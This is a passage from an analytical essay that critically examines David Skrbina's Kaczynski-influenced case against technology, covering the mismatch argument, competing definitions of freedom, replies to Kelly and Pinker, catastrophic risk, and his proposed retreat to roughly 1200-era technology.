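Skrbina also told Hsu that Kaczynski's writings never advocate violence. That is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, where Kaczynski says he had to kill people to get his message noticed. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen describes a 2016 book in which Kaczynski tells revolutionaries to have no scruples and not to fear even nuclear war. Moen (2019) takes care to say in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Skrbina does not endorse Kaczynski's calls for violence.

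Moen mainly criticizes Kaczynski for judging technology by unfair standards. For example, Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says such people could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people today could not be just as stoical about bureaucracy. Kaczynski answers that disease is part of nature while modern troubles are imposed. That difference might matter for assigning blame, but it does not make an illness hurt less. Kaczynski also leaves out technology's benefits, such as the more than doubling of average life expectancy worldwide since the late eighteenth century.

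By these standards, a low-tech life contains almost nothing bad and a high-tech life almost nothing good, so people have nothing to lose by destroying the system. Skrbina's four points omit this premise, and few people would accept it once it is stated. Moen does agree with Kaczynski that technology is hard to predict and that competition pushes groups to adopt it before anyone can regulate it. He challenges Kaczynski's admirers to defend the standards or reach the same conclusion without them.

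### The mismatch argument

Skrbina's mismatch argument can be read as an attempt at the second option, since it measures technology by health and sanity, which everybody values. In the introduction to *Technological Slavery*, he writes that the genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years. It had stone-tipped spears for only the last 100,000 of them, and left the hunter-gatherer life for farms, villages and cities only in the last 10,000. That is 0.5 percent of the total, equivalent to the last three months of a 50-year-old's life.

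Skrbina then imagines a man of 50 who has spent his life as a hunter-gatherer in Africa. His hosts give him a month on a farm, a month in a village, and a month touring cities, with jet aircraft, computers and nuclear reactors on the last day. Then they put him in a suit, give him a house in the suburbs and wish him luck. Skrbina says humanity as a whole is no better off than this man.

The man in the story would struggle because he has fifty years of habits, a language and a family that belong somewhere else. A baby born to hunter-gatherers and raised in the suburbs would have none of these problems. Skrbina anticipates this objection and says that people's bodies and minds remain "locked in the past" however they grow up. That makes his argument one about genes, which the story does not support.

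The percentage does not help much either, because genetic change depends on the number of generations and the strength of selection. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, long enough for most northern Europeans and some African herding peoples to acquire gene variants that let adults digest milk. Skrbina told Hsu that genetic change takes "centuries at least", and farming peoples have had up to a hundred centuries. Industry has existed for about ten generations, and the internet for about one. So genetic adaptation considerably weakens his argument against farming and village life, but hardly affects his argument against factories and screens.

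Culture adapts much faster. People with tropical bodies live in the Arctic because they learned to make warm clothes, and crowded cities became far healthier once they had sewers and clean water. But Skrbina and Kaczynski see much of this kind of adaptation as part of the problem. Skrbina told Hsu that people use entertainment and drugs to fit themselves to the system when they should change it. He may have a point about antidepressants, but it is harder to see how the objection applies to sewers.

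Hsu asked Skrbina whether some people might be well adapted to modern life. Skrbina said that a fair number function without extreme stress, but he thought that even they suffer in ways that are "hard to articulate". No evidence could count against the theory if distress shows that people are poorly adapted to modern life and a lack of visible distress only means that it is hidden.

The evidence Skrbina does offer is mixed. Obesity is a good example of mismatch, since a taste for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce. The 1.3 million road deaths each year are terrible, but they do not show that human nature is unsuited to cars. Skrbina also reports that about 26 percent of Americans count as mentally ill, but nobody has a Stone Age figure to compare that with. He told Hsu that the ancient Greeks had no word for depression, but Greek doctors wrote about *melancholia*, which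 they recognized by long-lasting fear and despondency.

What people evolved for is also not the same as what is good for them. The course notes *Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery* raise the worry that a natural state may favour having descendants without favouring happiness or fulfilment. Skrbina admits that primitive life was hard and sometimes cruel. The mismatch argument is a good reason to look for particular harms, especially recent ones, and to treat them. It does not show that people would be better off without advanced technology as a whole, and even if it did, it would give no reason to stop at the technology of about 1200, the level Skrbina favours.

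### Two meanings of freedom

But if drugs or genetic engineering removed the mismatch entirely and people became perfectly content, Kaczynski says they might be happy but would not be free. He compares them to domestic animals. Skrbina says a future in which the system moulds people to its needs would be undignified and dehumanizing. Since neither would be satisfied if the stress went away, their case ultimately rests on freedom.

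Kelly and Kaczynski mostly mean different things by freedom. Kelly counts it as the number of options a person has, while Kaczynski defines it as control over the conditions of one's own life. Kelly is right that a driver can reach far more places than a walker, and Kaczynski is right that the driver may be unable to keep a job without a car. More facts about cars would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

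Each writer's conclusion also follows in large part from his definition of freedom. Kaczynski says that nobody is free while a large organization has power over them, however kindly it behaves. Since advanced technology needs large organizations, it reduces freedom almost by definition. A vaccine gives parents more power over whether their child lives, which is as much a life-and-death matter as food or shelter. Strangely, Kaczynski's definition makes it hard to count this as a gain in freedom, because a large organization supplies the vaccine.

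Kelly's definition favors the opposite conclusion, because nearly every invention adds to what a person can do. The writer Nicholas Carr objected that progress also removes options, in an exchange quoted in The Dish's *Of Gods And Tech* (2011). Homer composed epic poems in his head, and Carr thinks a Homer born today could not. Kelly replied, in Rough Type's *Is technology a moral force?*, that he claims only a tiny net gain. But to show a net gain he has to decide how many new options make up for a lost one, and he cannot settle that by counting. The Society Pages' *A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants* also asks whether the "we" who live better includes the Chinese sweatshop workers who build iPads.

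Skrbina relies on Kaczynski's meaning of freedom. When people say they have no choice but to accept modern technology, he replies that they have admitted to being slaves, if comfortable ones. He also writes that a good life "requires almost nothing at all", so having more options would not impress him. He told Hsu that modern safety is like a perfect prison in which nobody ever gets hurt. The comparison would work if people were trying to get out, but Hsu's co-host said that most people, given the choice, would not go back a thousand years. Skrbina agreed, but said this was not the kind of issue on which to survey the masses. He has, however, twice cited a 2005 survey that classed 51 percent of North Americans as technological pessimists.

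## How does Skrbina answer techno-optimists and transhumanists?

Skrbina has mostly answered techno-optimists in conversation, when someone put their case to him. He seems not to have commented on the AI systems of the past two years, or to have published a reply to Kelly or to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and transhumanist who expects people to merge with superintelligent machines. He does know Kurzweil's work, and included some of it in his anthology *Confronting Technology* (2020), along with work by Bill Joy, the computer scientist who argued in *Wired* that some research is too dangerous to pursue.

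Kaczynski (2016) did reply to Kurzweil in *The techies' wet-dreams*, accusing him and like-minded "techies" of treating highly speculative ideas as near certainties and predicting a technological utopia within a few decades. But Skrbina told Hsu that he doesn't agree with everything Kaczynski says, so this reply can't be taken as Skrbina's own.

Skrbina came closer to the transhumanists' concerns in Kevin Barrett's interview *David Skrbina*, recorded in 2018. Barrett wanted to ban germline engineering, which changes the genes that children inherit, because parents would have to buy improvements for their children just to keep up with everyone else's. Skrbina agreed that a ban would be a good place to start. He added that in any competitive field, defenders of a new technology say a rival will develop it anyway, so "we have no choice". He finds this ironic because they also claim to control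 technology.

That is a fair answer to anyone who describes enhancement as a purely personal choice. If every parent pays for a taller child, no child has a better chance of making the basketball team. But the answer doesn't apply to improvements that are worth having whatever other people do, such as resistance to Alzheimer's disease.

Skrbina told Barrett that if Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were worried about AI, so was he. Barrett suggested that panpsychism makes the outlook worse, and Skrbina agreed, saying that if there is a mind behind these systems, they have a will and beliefs of their own, and a moral code very different from ours. But panpsychism gives no reason to expect such a code. If everything has some sort of mind, so does a pocket calculator, and a machine's danger depends on what it can do and what it aims at. Panpsychism even helps transhumanists who would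 welcome machine successors, because it answers the worry that such machines would have no inner life.

Skrbina still rejects the idea of welcoming a machine takeover. He said that sitting back while machines take over is "just suicide", because organisms survive by defending themselves. A transhumanist could accept this and propose that people defend themselves by upgrading themselves with technology. To answer that, Skrbina needs his wider claim that advanced technology is bad for people.

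### Pinker's evidence of progress

Skrbina defended that claim in an April 2019 interview, *Manifold Episode #7* (Hsu, 2019). The co-host brought up Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who argues from long-run statistics that people now live longer, healthier and less violent lives. Skrbina replied that the total amount of death and suffering must have gone up, because the world had about 400 million people in 1200 and has nearly 8 billion now. He added that people also die in ways nobody could once have imagined, such as plane crashes.

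Hsu pointed out that Pinker's claim is about each person's risk of being killed, and that a thousand years ago a person was much more likely to be killed by a neighbour. Hsu had the right comparison. If people in 1200 lived about 30 years on average, roughly 13 million died each year, against about 60 million today. Annual deaths have risen four- or fivefold, while the population has grown twentyfold. Anyone who adds up the suffering of 8 billion people should also count their pleasures.

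Skrbina also called Pinker and others like him apologists for the technological system, who promote it because they benefit from it. In his 2010 introduction, Skrbina had complained that critics attacked Kaczynski's character to avoid discussing his arguments, but here he did the same to Pinker and the others.

After Hsu's correction, Skrbina stopped relying on the death figures and fell back on his comparison of modern safety to a perfect prison. He said that the risk of a global catastrophe outweighs technology's benefits, whatever the short-term statistics show. He also cited mental illness, saying that about ten percent of Americans take antidepressants, whereas depression was unknown in the ancient world.

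The co-host objected that a thing can exist without a word for it. Skrbina then appealed to the literature of the period, and finally conceded that the point is hard to prove either way. In 2010 he had written, more cautiously, that depression, suicide, anxiety and several other conditions were "rarely seen in ancient times". Greek literature is an odd source of support for his view, because it depicts both despair and suicide. Greek doctors described melancholia, and Homer's Bellerophon wanders alone, eating his heart out and avoiding other people. In the surviving plays of Sophocles, Ajax, Jocasta, Antigone, Haemon, Eurydice and Deianira all kill themselves. Tragedies don't show how common such suffering was, and depression may well have been rarer then. But antidepressant prescriptions are a poor measure of the change, because the Greeks had no antidepressants.

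The claim would support Skrbina's argument if it were true. The Greeks had farms, cities and metal tools, so good mental health among them would suggest that people can live happily with about as much technology as he wants to keep.

Skrbina says less about people who report that they are fine. *Meaning and Morality in the Modern Age*, a recent Human Progress interview with Pinker, cites Gallup's finding that 80 percent of Americans are satisfied with their own lives, though only 20 percent are satisfied with the way the country is going. Such high personal satisfaction is hard to reconcile with widespread hidden misery. But people can get used to bad conditions, and there are no polls from the thirteenth century for comparison.

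### What people choose, and who has to prove what

Kelly's main evidence that technology helps people is the choices they make, above all the choice to move to cities. Skrbina accepts that most people would not go back, but he told Hsu that they look only at the benefits and don't connect their troubles with their technological way of life.

There is some support for this in the opening pages of Kelly's own *What Technology Wants*, where he recalls that television commercials told people to acquire more technologies, and "they obeyed". Hsu's co-host added the example of New Yorkers, who score low on happiness surveys but mostly don't want to leave. They may be making a mistake, or they may want something other than happiness, and we can't tell which from their choice alone.

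Skrbina's reply that people miss the harms of technology is weak when he applies it to daily life and much stronger when he applies it to catastrophe. A woman who moves to a city learns within months how much rent, noise and loneliness she has to put up with, and she can write home about it. She doesn't learn how much an industrial world adds to the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and her own contribution to that risk is too small to affect her decision. Her choice is therefore good evidence about the burdens that fall on her but almost no evidence about dangers that everybody shares.

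He also says that the burden of proof lies on those who want to carry on. People defend technology with the saying "no pain, no gain", which Skrbina tests in his 2010 introduction. He says this would be fine if the pains were predictable, manageable and fairly shared, and if the gains were real improvements. He thinks technology fails on all counts. Henry Ford could not foresee urban sprawl or wars over oil, and the inventors of aerosol propellants could not know they would damage the ozone layer.

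Skrbina told Barrett that a technology may solve one problem and introduce three new ones. Kelly, in EconTalk's *Kelly on Technology and What Technology Wants* (2010), again saw slightly more benefit than harm. Neither count means much, because a "problem" can be as minor as a sore wrist or as serious as a changed climate.

Skrbina's test is a reasonable one for new inventions, whose makers often impose risks on people who never agreed to them. But giving up modern technology would also be an experiment, and it does badly on the same test. Nobody can predict the pains it would cause, and they would fall hardest on infants and the sick. When Hsu asked about this, Skrbina said it "remains to be seen" whether the result would be a net gain, but moments later he contradicted himself by saying that retrenchment has all the evidence in its favour. He also expected a simpler system to resolve antibiotic-resistant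 disease, but without antibiotics, people would lose the drugs that cure other infections.

### An illustration: steady gains and a yearly risk of ruin

Skrbina's appeal to catastrophe can withstand most of these objections, but how far it succeeds depends on the size of the risk. As a made-up example, suppose technology raises human welfare by 1 percent a year, the lower end of Kelly's recent estimate, and each year carries a fixed chance *p* of ruin, after which welfare stays at zero. Expected welfare after a century is then (1.01 × (1 − *p*))^100 times its starting level.

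| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of getting through the century | Expected welfare (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.70 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.64 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.99 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.36 |

A yearly risk of about 1 percent would cancel out the gains. If the yearly gain were only 0.1 percent, Kelly's older figure, a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent would be enough.

This calculation favors Kelly because it treats a world 2.7 times better off as enough to offset a 63 percent chance of ruin within the century, and hardly anyone would take that bet. It also favors Skrbina because it assumes that a world without growth would be perfectly safe. People with the technology of 1200 would be safe from engineered diseases but more exposed to natural ones. Skrbina told Hsu that catastrophic risk makes technology a complete loss, but he gave no figure for the risk. If the risk were half a percent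 a year, technology would still be a net benefit by this measure.

### Retrenchment

Skrbina proposes retrenchment as an alternative to a sudden collapse. People would withdraw advanced technology over about a century, until they were left with the technology of roughly the year 1200, which included books but not printing. He told Barrett that going slowly would let people get used to doing without things and check their progress. When people ask whether he wants them to live in a cave, Skrbina answers that humans have always used tools and only need to decide which ones to use.

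Skrbina pointed to Athens around 500 BC as evidence that a high culture needs very little, perhaps four or five metals, some simple machines and agriculture. Hsu objected that a few Athenians had time for philosophy partly because of slavery. Skrbina called slavery incidental and cited Socrates, a poor stonemason. But Socrates wrote nothing, and most of what we know of his thought comes from Plato, who was rich. When Hsu mentioned that early farmers were shorter than hunter-gatherers and had worse teeth, Skrbina conceded that 1200 might not be far enough back.

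Even a gradual retreat over a century would require a steep fall in population. By Skrbina's figure, the world of 1200 supported 400 million people. To reach that number from 8 billion in a century, the population would have to fall by about 3 percent a year. Even if better crops and hygiene allowed the tools of 1200 to support a billion, it would have to fall by 2 percent a year, and no country has ever shrunk that fast for that long by having fewer children.

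Skrbina has tried to win people over by argument. In the notes to a podcast interview, *Episode 86* (2022), the hosts invite listeners to join his "Anti-Tech Collective". But he told Hsu that persuading people will probably take a catastrophe, with perhaps millions of deaths, and that he hopes for a small one. In 2010 he wrote that once the crisis is obvious to everyone it will be far too late. So the disaster has to be big enough to persuade people but still leave them time to act. They also have to blame technology for it rather than treat it as, say, a medical problem. Less than a year after the interview with Hsu, Covid-19 broke out and killed millions. Most governments treated it as a medical problem, and people turned to new vaccines and video calls.

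### Rivals, cheats and rebuilders

Hsu's main practical objection was that any country that gives up its technology is finished if its rivals keep theirs. Skrbina proposed a rough global agreement, perhaps through the United Nations, under which nations would each move at their own pace, verify one another's progress and penalize those who refused. In the meantime, countries could protect their economies with laws and trade measures. He added that a country that pressed ahead would suffer from its own technology, through psychological stress or local disasters. Even if that is true, such a country could still invade its neighbour.

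Hsu then asked how anyone would enforce the agreement. The nuclear powers can restrain others because they have arsenals and satellites of their own. In a world that had given up satellites, nobody would see a determined group in North Korea building missiles. Skrbina answered that nuclear disarmament works step by step, with each side checking on the other. That model is sensible for the early steps but works less well towards the end, when the inspectors have lost their instruments and a single hidden missile could be decisive.

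The co-host asked what would stop people from rebuilding if they still knew how. Skrbina said they would lack the energy, because modern society was built using easily reached fossil fuels that are now gone. He expected that within a few decades, extracting the remaining fuel would take more energy than the fuel would yield. This is doubtful, since surface mines in Wyoming still produce about two fifths of American coal, and most estimates put the energy return on fossil fuels well above break-even. An earlier retrenchment would also leave more fuel in the ground. Hsu added that forests would grow back, and that the Chinese produced a lot of iron and steel long ago.

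Hsu argued that a stable low-tech world would therefore need a strict ban on innovation, and perhaps violence to enforce it. Skrbina replied that rebuilding would take centuries, and that the people of that time would have to deal with it. A delay that long would be very valuable if the danger is as close as he thinks. But it is strange for him to leave the problem to future generations when he complains, in the 2010 introduction, that reactor waste will stay deadly for millennia.

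### Rolling back a law of nature

Skrbina's metaphysics makes his politics harder to defend. If technology is a law of nature on a par with gravity, a treaty to reverse it seems futile. People can counteract a law of nature locally, as when a dam holds water up a hillside for decades. But a dam needs upkeep, and Skrbina lets later generations decide whether to restrain technology.

Skrbina's physics does allow for an escape from the technological system, because if complex structures last only while energy flows through them, technology could shrink when energy runs short, as a hurricane dies over land. He told Hsu that people will have to retrench if fossil fuels fail and neither solar nor nuclear power replaces them. In the 2010 introduction, he wondered whether the technological system contains the seeds of its own destruction, and said that this might be the only hope. This fits his determinism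 well enough, but he is forecasting a decline that people could at most manage.

A planned retrenchment requires much of the control that people supposedly lack. Skrbina accepts most of Kaczynski's argument, which includes the premise that nobody can reform the system. Yet Skrbina would end the system by international agreement, relying on the governments he blames for driving technology forward. His publisher goes further, promising in its description of *The Metaphysics of Technology* that philosophical analysis can mitigate the risks.

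If governments could cooperate well enough to dismantle most modern technology over a hundred years, they could presumably also ban killer drones and engineered germs while keeping vaccines, and it would certainly be easier to get them to agree to that. Skrbina told Barrett that he would like to begin with the most dangerous technologies and then go on to others. To justify going on, he would have to explain why a selective ban must fail among governments capable of a nearly total one. His best reason is that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will turn out to be dangerous. One of his examples is aerosol propellants, but the selective ban that phased out those chemicals worked.
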